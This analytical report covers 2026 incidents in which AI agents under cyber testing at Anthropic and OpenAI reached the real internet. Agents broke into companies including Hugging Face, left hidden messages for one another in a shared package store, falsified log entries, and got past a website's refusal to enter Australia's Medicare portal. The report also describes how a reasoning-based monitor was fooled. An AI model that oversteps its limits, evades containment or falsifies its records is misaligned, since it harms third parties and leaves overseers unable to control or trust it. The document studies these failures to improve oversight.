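Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

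The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of finding one. Irregular adds that automatic monitoring is difficult because the logs of such tests are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, and the real attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run. These are reasonable explanations for why nobody spotted the incidents, but they don't explain why nobody noticed the internet connection.

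The July review also missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic had looked at the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agent it relied on to find them missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set, which included the run with the incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

The reviewers were looking for errors in Anthropic's understanding of what its models could access, but they relied on an understanding of that access to decide where to look. A firm would have the same problem if it searched for stray credentials only on servers that its inventory listed as holding credentials. The reviewers could check what had happened in the selected runs, but they could not show that Anthropic had selected the right ones.

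Anthropic's next search avoided most of this difficulty. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of actual internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It took far more work than checking a connection before a test, and Anthropic needed the search because it had no reliable record of which runs had been connected.

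Even a complete set of transcripts contains only what the model wrote and what its tools returned. Logs of network traffic would be an independent record. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. He said Anthropic had not addressed a similar question in his earlier letter. Anthropic wrote in its July report that both companies could have reviewed "transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", so some network logs probably existed.

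In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some of them on US government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered these events in late September, after the large search. Anthropic considers them less severe, so they do not contradict its September assurance of "no others of similar severity", which did not rule out less severe events.

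### The same tests at other developers

Other Irregular customers were also affected. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the test environments behind an incident that Meta disclosed and another that involved OpenAI's models. In the OpenAI case, the fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison (2026). CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved.

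A developer that uses an outside tester gets a second opinion on its model. But if several developers use the same tester, a mistake in one test environment can mislead all of them, and they cannot discover it by comparing results.

Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which originated in a single exercise. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and the fourth used another challenge in the same environment. Irregular may mean that one fault in its network affected them all. But its post focuses on the company name that matched a real domain, and that match explains only one of Anthropic's four incidents, the one involving Opus 4.7.

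Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website had weak security and most of the leading models could have broken into it. Irregular is probably right about the models' capability. But that doesn't settle whether a model will break into a company it has reason to think is real, and Anthropic changed its answer to that question over the summer.

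### Operational failure or misalignment

*Misalignment* means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intends, even if the model is working as built. In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic reasoned that it had given the models a false picture of their situation. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

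The evidence for this was mostly what the models wrote while they worked. In a letter published on 10 August by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 22 members of Congress pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning omits factors that influence a model. They asked whether the company had used any other method to test whether the models held the beliefs they stated.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company did not believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

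Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps. In replays, stronger signs of a real internet made the model much more likely to write that its target might be real, but hardly changed its readiness to act. It reliably gave up its original route only when a line of text stated explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

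The internal research model also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays.

The false prompt and the open connection do not fully explain what happened. The model must also account for part of it, because different models behaved very differently in the same position. Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the harmful plan took shape. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, most of the older models in between 53 and 67 percent, and two newer ones in all of them. The ranking changed with the transcript. Opus 5, one of the two that always held back on the Mythos 5 transcript, almost never did on the internal research model's transcript. Each replay covers a single step and includes another model's earlier actions, so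 the results give only a rough idea of what each model would have done from the start.

An operator can know about an internet connection and still be surprised by what a model does with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately switched on internet access for one of its tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

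Still, the operational explanation better accounts for why the four incidents happened when they did. Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred if the test machines had been isolated as intended, and this seems right. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly says that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". The models used an internet connection that was already open. Isolation would also have been more dependable than better training, since even the newer models took harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5 itself.

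But operators will be wrong about access again, and when they are, the model may be the first to find the evidence. A model that stops and reports a real website protects an operator that does not know about the connection, much as Railway's 48-hour delay now protects customers who do not know what their tokens allow. Mythos 5 had the evidence and carried on. Besides not knowing about the connection, Anthropic did not know that the model might do this, because none of its tests before release had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

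Anthropic did not describe the incidents consistently to Congress. The newsletter thezvi reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who quotes a letter in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says that Anthropic later retracted this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the matter could have been handled better. The quotation may come from Anthropic's 24 August reply to Casar or from a later letter. In a follow-up letter, Casar quoted the August reply several times, but not this passage, and asked for a further answer by 15 September.

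If the sentence dates from August, it gave a view that Anthropic was about to revise. If it dates from after 9 September, it left out the most important findings of the company's own assessment. Its wording is defensible in a narrow sense, because Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own. But it would have given a reader in Congress little idea that the company was worried about how one of its models reasoned.

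Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. An operator that already believed the environment was simulated, and relied on that monitor alone, would have had its mistake reinforced.

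## OpenAI and Hugging Face: warning signs that did not reach those in charge of the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In May, OpenAI staff had seen agents sending each other messages and using the internet without permission, and responders came across the messages again in June. But according to the company, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the messages in early July, a few days before the intrusion. This differs from the Anthropic case, in which nobody had noticed the open connection.

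In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not discover this until August and told the Australian government in September.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August, is the main source for what people inside the company knew. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay METR, but it set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed scope left out the events of May, the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. METR therefore could not check OpenAI's account of who knew what. The company also had legal reasons to word that account carefully,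 since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### A software store that every agent could reach

The test, called ExploitGym, gives a model a piece of software with a known weakness and measures whether the model can develop a working attack on it. OpenAI switched off its usual filters, as Anthropic did in its own tests, and launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment without direct internet access. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

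The agents had to install ordinary software packages to do their work. OpenAI ran an internal store, a commercial product called Artifactory, which fetched the packages so that the agents would not need the internet. All the agents used the same store. METR understands that the product's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate, so an agent could see traces of other agents there and leave something for them to find.

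### What staff saw between May and July

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left messages for each other in the store during training | Apparently nobody noticed |
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed messages and some of the internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Nobody noticed for nine days |
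| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the store offline |
| 7 July | Began new tests | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Apparently nobody noticed |
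| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody noticed |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led responders to stop the tests |

OpenAI devotes one sentence to the team that noticed the activity in May. It does not name the team or say whether anyone there reported what they had seen.

The alert on 27 June came from a monitoring tool that had detected the scanning. Responders worked out that agents in ExploitGym were using the store as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised against stopping the run. They did not know that the agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before. Responders discovered this on 5 July, after heavy activity made the store fail.

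OpenAI then rebuilt the store, removed a credential that the agents had shared, blocked the routes they had used and reported the flaw to the store's maker, JFrog. OpenAI writes that, at this point, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The agents regained internet access less than two days after the store was rebuilt.

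The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to having administrative access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over six days in July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

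OpenAI learned of its part in the attack because the agents went on to act inside OpenAI's own systems, where a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on 19 July. This activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies established that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's store.

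### A credential with unforeseen uses

OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for installing packages from the store. The agents used it to build the first message board without needing to exploit any flaw. They also started from this credential when they gained administrator control in June. Like the web domain token at PocketOS, the credential looked harmless because the people who issued it had only one use in mind.

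Finding the other use would not have been difficult. An engineer could have had one agent save a file in the store and checked whether a second agent could read it. OpenAI believed the agents were isolated from each other, and this test would have shown that they were not.

After the credential was removed in July, the agents soon found another way to leave messages, which METR says required only the permissions needed to install packages. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to change the store itself, for example by giving each agent a separate copy. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI suggested to The Stack that agents could instead request packages, which a person or another agent would put in a read-only location. This would be slower, but it would remove the shared space.

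The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that the environment was being monitored. Keirstead had also commented in July, before OpenAI published the details, that apparently nobody had been monitoring it.

The escape depended on previously unknown flaws in the store's software, which no list of permissions would have included. However, the agents found these flaws within weeks, so OpenAI could perhaps have found some of them first by having a model search for them under closer control. The company is now developing tools that use its models to test its research systems regularly.

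### Security assumptions that lagged behind the models

A *threat model* is an organisation's set of assumptions about who or what might attack its systems, and how. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers can focus on only a few things at once.

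Some OpenAI staff already understood part of the danger. On 1 July the engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might help "in an overzealous fashion" and try to take full control of a machine. The Stack, which reported on the talk, points out that he was describing almost exactly what later happened, though agents had already taken administrator control of the store five days before he spoke. Responders did not discover this until four days after the talk. The Stack also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to this kind of hacking incident.

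Bhardwaj's talk was about isolating each agent more strongly. OpenAI had worked hard on this, but it mattered less than the shared store that connected the environments. The assumption that agents would work alone was also wrong. METR found that they assigned each other tasks and reached some goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An estimate of what one agent could do would not have accounted for this cooperation.

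OpenAI also had unexamined evidence in its training records. After the incident, it reviewed one of the experimental model's training runs and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped the model complete its task.

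The test itself made things worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, though it would have lost some information about its most capable models.

The agents were mistaken about the test as well. They had worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, so they could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone.

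It is hard to blame OpenAI for failing to predict all of this, since the test was meant to show what the models could do. But for the same reason, the test environment should have been strong enough to contain a model that did much better than expected.

### Separate observations that nobody combined

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen most of what they needed to recognise the danger. A team had seen agents communicate and reach the internet. Responders had linked the message board to movement through the network, and either they or others had found that agents controlled the store. Together, these observations suggest that many agents were sharing what they learned about getting out, but any one of them alone could be mistaken for a technical fault or a single agent that had gone too far.

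This resembles the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA. It also fits two of the explanations Hopkins drew from Turner's work: nobody combines the pieces, or the organisation has no category for the information. OpenAI says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may require several specialist teams. A security responder may see messages between agents as an odd use of storage, while a researcher who studies model behaviour would find them much more alarming.

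The setting probably also made the June alert less alarming. Unexplained scanning on a network would normally make people suspect an intruder, but the responders traced this scanning to a test in which models were supposed to attack software, which may have seemed to explain it. Irregular made a similar point about Anthropic's tests.

In July, OpenAI acted on this partial understanding. It treated the compromise as a flaw in the store and fixed the routes it knew about. But the experimental model had been trained while the first message board existed, and fixing the software did not change what it had learned. Its agents set up a new board the day after testing resumed. If the team that saw the messages in May had got the training stopped or the store changed, the model might have had less opportunity to learn to use the store this way. Acting then would probably have done more good than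 stopping the run on 27 June.

### Whether OpenAI lacked awareness

"Lack of awareness" describes only part of the case. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening, and if the company's account is right, its leaders did not know about the message board in early July. But when the on-call staff decided on 27 June that the run could continue, they knew about the messages and the movement through the network. They may not have understood how serious this was, which would be a misjudgement rather than a lack of awareness.

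The phrase also does not explain why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. By then responders knew that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, which was arguably reason enough to keep the tests paused, even without the message board. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, but the leaders presumably knew about the compromise, since it had become a formal security incident. Telling them about the messages might have led to a longer pause, or just to one more repair.

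Axios writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI says more cautiously that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is easier to interpret in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month. If there were hundreds, their decision is easier to understand, although they had already done the hard work of tracing this one to its source.

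OpenAI's new rules cover the decision to pause as well as the monitoring. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued by default, and somebody had to make a case for stopping it. The new rule makes pausing the default, so staff would no longer have to understand what the agents were doing before they acted. The company is also specifying who may pause a test and who must approve its restart.

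OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood, and an alert alone had not been enough in June.

The monitoring also depends on accurate records. OpenAI says it observed no case in which the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. Both could be true if the logs correctly recorded results the agents had already falsified. The cases METR found were small experiments, and it could not rule out others that were harder to detect. It saw no comparable interest among the agents in disguising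 their written reasoning, so the reasoning may be the more reliable record for now.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for information about public spending on medicine in an internal test, running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal publishes aggregate statistics, mostly for researchers. After the site refused some of its requests, the agent broke in on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data, including internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

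The task involved searching the internet, so the agent apparently had internet access by design. Even if OpenAI had closed every unauthorised connection its staff noticed in May, this agent could still have reached the portal. To prevent the breach, the company would have needed tighter limits on which sites the agent could use, or monitoring that stopped it when it began to get around a refusal.

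OpenAI learned about the breach from a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The company waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to notify people even if the information is partial, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

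The notice went to a mailbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "unacceptable". The email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, and the agency's security team first looked at it the following afternoon. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening.

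The news then travelled slowly through the government. The minister responsible for the agency learned of the breach about a week after the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both learned of it nine days after the email, the institute after an official in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's head of information security replied that the team had so far concentrated on the breach "from a cyber incident perspective". As at OpenAI, people had classified the event as a security problem, and the initial response did not include specialists in AI behaviour.

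### How long OpenAI took to find out

| What the agents did | When OpenAI's staff found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sent their first message through the store, 12 May | Around 26 May | About two weeks |
| Gained administrator control of the store, 26 June | 5 July | Nine days |
| Broke into Hugging Face, from 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Entered the Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | Up to eight weeks |

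Anthropic took even longer to find its January incident. These delays are far longer than the 13 hours in which agents spread through Hugging Face's servers. An operator that learns of such an intrusion nine days later can apologise and help with repairs, but can no longer prevent the damage.

The table includes only actions that somebody has discovered, so it may understate the typical delay. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By early October the company had notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

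The affected organisations could not be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face detected its intrusion within days, but Services Australia did not, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. An agent's operator has records of what the agent did, while the owner of an old statistics website may see only a few unusual requests among thousands.

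### What the Australian inquiry recommended

The joint parliamentary committee on AI began work in August, before anyone in Australia knew about the breach. It wrote to Albanese on 12 October that the incident and its late disclosure showed the need for robust safeguards for Australian data. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

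Its final report followed in November with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. They include setting clear deadlines for reporting incidents and giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports as grounds for penalties, although regulators could still investigate independently.

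On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore cannot compare the government's conclusions about its own nine-day delay with the tabled emails. One recommendation is to "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that this does not yet create a duty to report. Also on 10 November, the government announced plans for binding standards and a new regulator, which will need legislation.

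OpenAI says it would support compulsory reporting. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. But it would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when the company did not know there was anything to report. It could also discourage companies from searching their old records, since every discovery would create a legal duty and some bad publicity. The proposed protection from penalties might reduce this problem. The embedded evaluators might help more, provided they can see alerts like the one on 27 June and report them to someone who can stop the test.

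## How much organisations know about the AI agents they run, and how they can find out

OpenAI and Anthropic could at least search detailed records of what their agents had done. Many other operators have no such records, and some do not know how many agents they run. In two surveys from 2026, about half of the organisations could not confidently identify all their agents, or lacked an automated central inventory. Companies that sell security software paid for these surveys, so the true share is uncertain. An operator can still find out what its agents can reach by working out which services each credential opens and then testing the result.

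### What operators say about their agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, ran a survey for Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports another survey by the alliance, this one for Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and agents, covers security chiefs in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey for another vendor, Cequence Security.

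| Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Do you have strong visibility of your agents? | 68% yes |
| Token Security | The same 418 people | Did you discover an unknown agent in the past year? | 82% yes, half of them more than once |
| Okta | 306 security chiefs and other senior security staff, June 2026 | Can you identify all your agents? | 47% agree |
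| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Do agents often get more access than they need? | 74% agree |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with at least 1,000 employees, published September 2026 | Are you confident that your agents have no more access than they need? | 94% very or somewhat confident |

In Token's survey, 68 percent of respondents claimed strong visibility and 82 percent had discovered an unknown agent, so at least 50 percent must have reported both. Both answers could be honest, because a firm that searches well will find agents it didn't know about. The 18 percent who discovered none may include some of the worst informed, since a firm that never searches won't find any.

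Somebody in the organisation presumably knew about these agents in most cases, since somebody had set them up. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* specifies that the agent or workflow was new to the security or IT staff. Respondents most often reported finding such agents in internal automation tools (51 percent) and on language-model platforms (47 percent).

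Few organisations keep a current list of the AI agents they run. Strata Identity, another vendor, paid the Cloud Security Alliance to survey organisations in September and October 2025. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21 percent of those surveyed had a registry of agents that updates in real time, and 32 percent had one that does not. Most of the others planned to build one within a year. Only 28 percent of all those surveyed could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

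Aembit's and Cequence's respondents gave almost opposite answers about excess access, probably largely because the questions were worded differently. Aembit's respondents reacted to a general statement about AI agents, and most who agreed did so only "somewhat", while Cequence's respondents judged their own organisations' agents. When Cequence asked about actual practice, only 33 percent said that new agents received just the access their task required, while 38 percent used broad standing access with periodic reviews, according to TechInformed. Answers about what an organisation does are probably more reliable than answers about how confident its managers feel, so the 94 percent figure deserves little weight.

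Many agents also use somebody else's account. In Baron's survey, which allowed several answers, 43 percent of organisations ran agents on shared accounts, 31 percent under an employee's identity, and 36 percent under the agent's own identity. An agent on an employee's account can open whatever the employee can open, as at Amazon, and the logs may show only the employee's name. A third of the respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. A colleague may have known, but as IT and security professionals, the respondents were more likely to know than most.

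The security chiefs Okta surveyed were about as unsure of what their agents could access as of how many they had. Forty-six percent agreed that they could centrally control what agents reach, and 45 percent that they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30 percent agreed strongly. Roughly 80 percent of those who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were remained highly concerned about excessive access. Their concern is reasonable, because a list of agents does not by itself show what each one can access.

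Knowledge about an organisation's agents may stay in one department. For SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), a research firm asked 353 people with security responsibilities which teams had been told about all the data that agents could reach. Of these, 71 percent said IT had, 47 percent said compliance, 39 percent said legal teams and 34 percent said executives. A compliance officer might see that an agent should not be able to read medical records, but only if somebody tells her that it can. Most respondents worked in IT and security, so they may have overestimated how much their own department had been told, and may not have known what colleagues had told the lawyers. IT staff could also have given other teams incorrect information.

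### Why vendors' surveys may overstate the problem

Three vendors, Token Security, Aembit and Zenity, each wrote their questionnaire with the alliance's analysts. Zenity's survey had 445 responses. The analysts interpreted the answers themselves, which gives some protection against bias. But a company that sells tools for discovering agents has a good reason to ask about undiscovered agents, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

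Some of the exaggeration comes from how sponsors report the answers. SailPoint announced that 96 percent of technology professionals consider AI agents a growing security threat, but that figure includes the 30 percent of respondents who answered "No, but they will be in the future". SailPoint also reports that agents at 80 percent of companies had performed unintended actions, counting everyone who did not answer "never". One of the listed actions was using the internet, which many agents are supposed to do. In the headline of its press release for Token, the alliance stated that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents had said that they discovered one, so they already knew about it when they answered.

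Token's and Cequence's surveys both found that 65 percent of organisations had experienced an incident with an agent. In Token's survey, every affected organisation reported material harm to its business. In Cequence's, 29 percent of all respondents reported measurable harm and 36 percent had stopped the agent before it did damage, so fewer than half of the affected organisations reported measurable harm. The surveys probably counted different things as incidents.

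Okta reports that companies with "advanced" governance can stop a misbehaving agent faster. But companies chose their own category, and Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time control of access, so the result is close to circular. Okta's comparisons between countries are also weak because the national samples are small. Germany, for example, supplied 8.5 percent of the sample, or about 26 people.

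*Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a claim by the vendor Gravitee that businesses in the US and UK have deployed 7,239,650 agents. Gravitee had surveyed 750 technology executives. If many firms cannot list their own agents, nobody can know the total for both countries that precisely.

Surveys can also understate the problem, because respondents cannot report an agent that nobody has found, and a security chief may be reluctant to admit to poor control. It seems safe to conclude that many large organisations have incomplete knowledge of their agents, but not safe to rely on any particular percentage.

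### What US government auditors found

Government audits are better evidence, because auditors examine the records themselves and have no product to sell. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined agencies' inventories of their AI uses for the 2022 fiscal year. Five agencies gave complete information about every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required items, such as a system's stage of development. Two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

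Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) adds that some inventories contained duplicate entries. Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds* reports that the agencies blamed staff errors, different interpretations of the instructions, and expected changes in a system's stage of development.

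Three-quarters of these agencies therefore made at least one error in a list they had official instructions for compiling. But a blank field is often just a clerical error and does not show that an agency had lost track of a system. The inventories also date from before agents were common, and they listed uses of AI, not what each system could reach. An auditor checking an inventory for errors will also not easily notice a system that nobody entered.

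What the government has since learned about its use of AI depends on the same kind of list. For a 2025 report on generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it, and reviewed the inventories of all but the Department of Defense, which does not have to submit one. This selection would have missed any agency that used generative AI without reporting it.

### How to trace what an agent can reach

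The Cloud Security Alliance says an inventory should show which agents exist, where they run, which systems they can touch, which credentials they hold, who approved them and who owns them. A list of the credentials an agent was given is not enough to establish which systems it can touch, because the agent may find others. Such a list would have omitted the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file when it went looking for one.

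To find an agent's effective access, the engineer can draw a map of identities, credentials and resources. An arrow from a credential to a resource means that the credential opens the resource. An arrow in the other direction means that anyone who can read the resource will find the credential there. She then works outwards from the agent:

1. List the accounts the agent acts under, the credentials it has, and the machine it runs on.
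2. Add every resource that these open.
3. Search those resources for more credentials, and add what turns up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

The process has to end, because an organisation has a limited number of credentials and resources. She then compares the resources she has reached with the intended ones to find the access gap.

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests. The agency wants it to read the repairs mailbox, look up tenancy records and book tradespeople in a calendar, and has given it a credential for each task. The login for the tenancy records also opens the rent ledger, because the accounts office uses the same login. The calendar token comes from the office manager's account and also opens the shared drive.

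| Round | Credentials the agent can use | New resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox password, database login, calendar token | Repairs mailbox, tenancy records, rent ledger, calendar, shared drive |
| 2 | Cloud storage key, from an old backup script on the shared drive | Tenants' identity documents, backups |
| 3 | Website password, from a settings file in the backups | Website |
| 4 | Nothing new | None |

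The map shows that the agent can reach eight resources, although the agency meant it to reach three. The engineer then tests the map by trying to connect to all ten of the agency's systems from the agent's server, using the agent's identity. A test from her laptop would show her own access, which may be quite different from the agent's.

| Resource | Intended | Reachable on the map | Reachable in the test |
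|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs mailbox | yes | yes | yes |
| Tenancy records | yes | yes | yes |
| Calendar | yes | yes | yes |
| Rent ledger | no | yes | yes |
| Shared drive | no | yes | yes |
| Identity documents | no | yes | yes |
| Backups | no | yes | yes |
| Website | no | yes | no |
| Payroll system | no | no | yes |
| Bank account | no | no | no |

The map and the test both give eight resources, but they differ on two. The website password failed because somebody had changed it since the backup. The payroll system accepts any machine on the office network without a password, so no credential on the map led to it. The engineer now has to search the payroll system for credentials too, and in this example she finds none.

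Three changes would close the whole gap. A token that covers only the calendar would cut the agent off from the shared drive, and therefore from the storage key, the identity documents and the backups. The agent also needs a database login that opens only the tenancy records, and the payroll system needs a password. The agency should also take the storage key off the shared drive, since the next agent or employee with access could use it.

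The test should do no damage. The engineer can open one harmless record to confirm that a credential allows reading. She can create a dummy record and delete it to check whether the credential allows deletion. She should test reading, changing and deleting separately.

When organisations map what an agent can reach, they can easily miss indirect routes. An agent that can read a mailbox can request a new password for any account registered to that address. Permission to edit a file can also matter more than permission to read it. If the backup script runs every night with the storage key, an agent that can edit the script can make it copy or delete the backups, even if the key itself is hidden. An agent with little access may also be able to ask one with more access to act for it.

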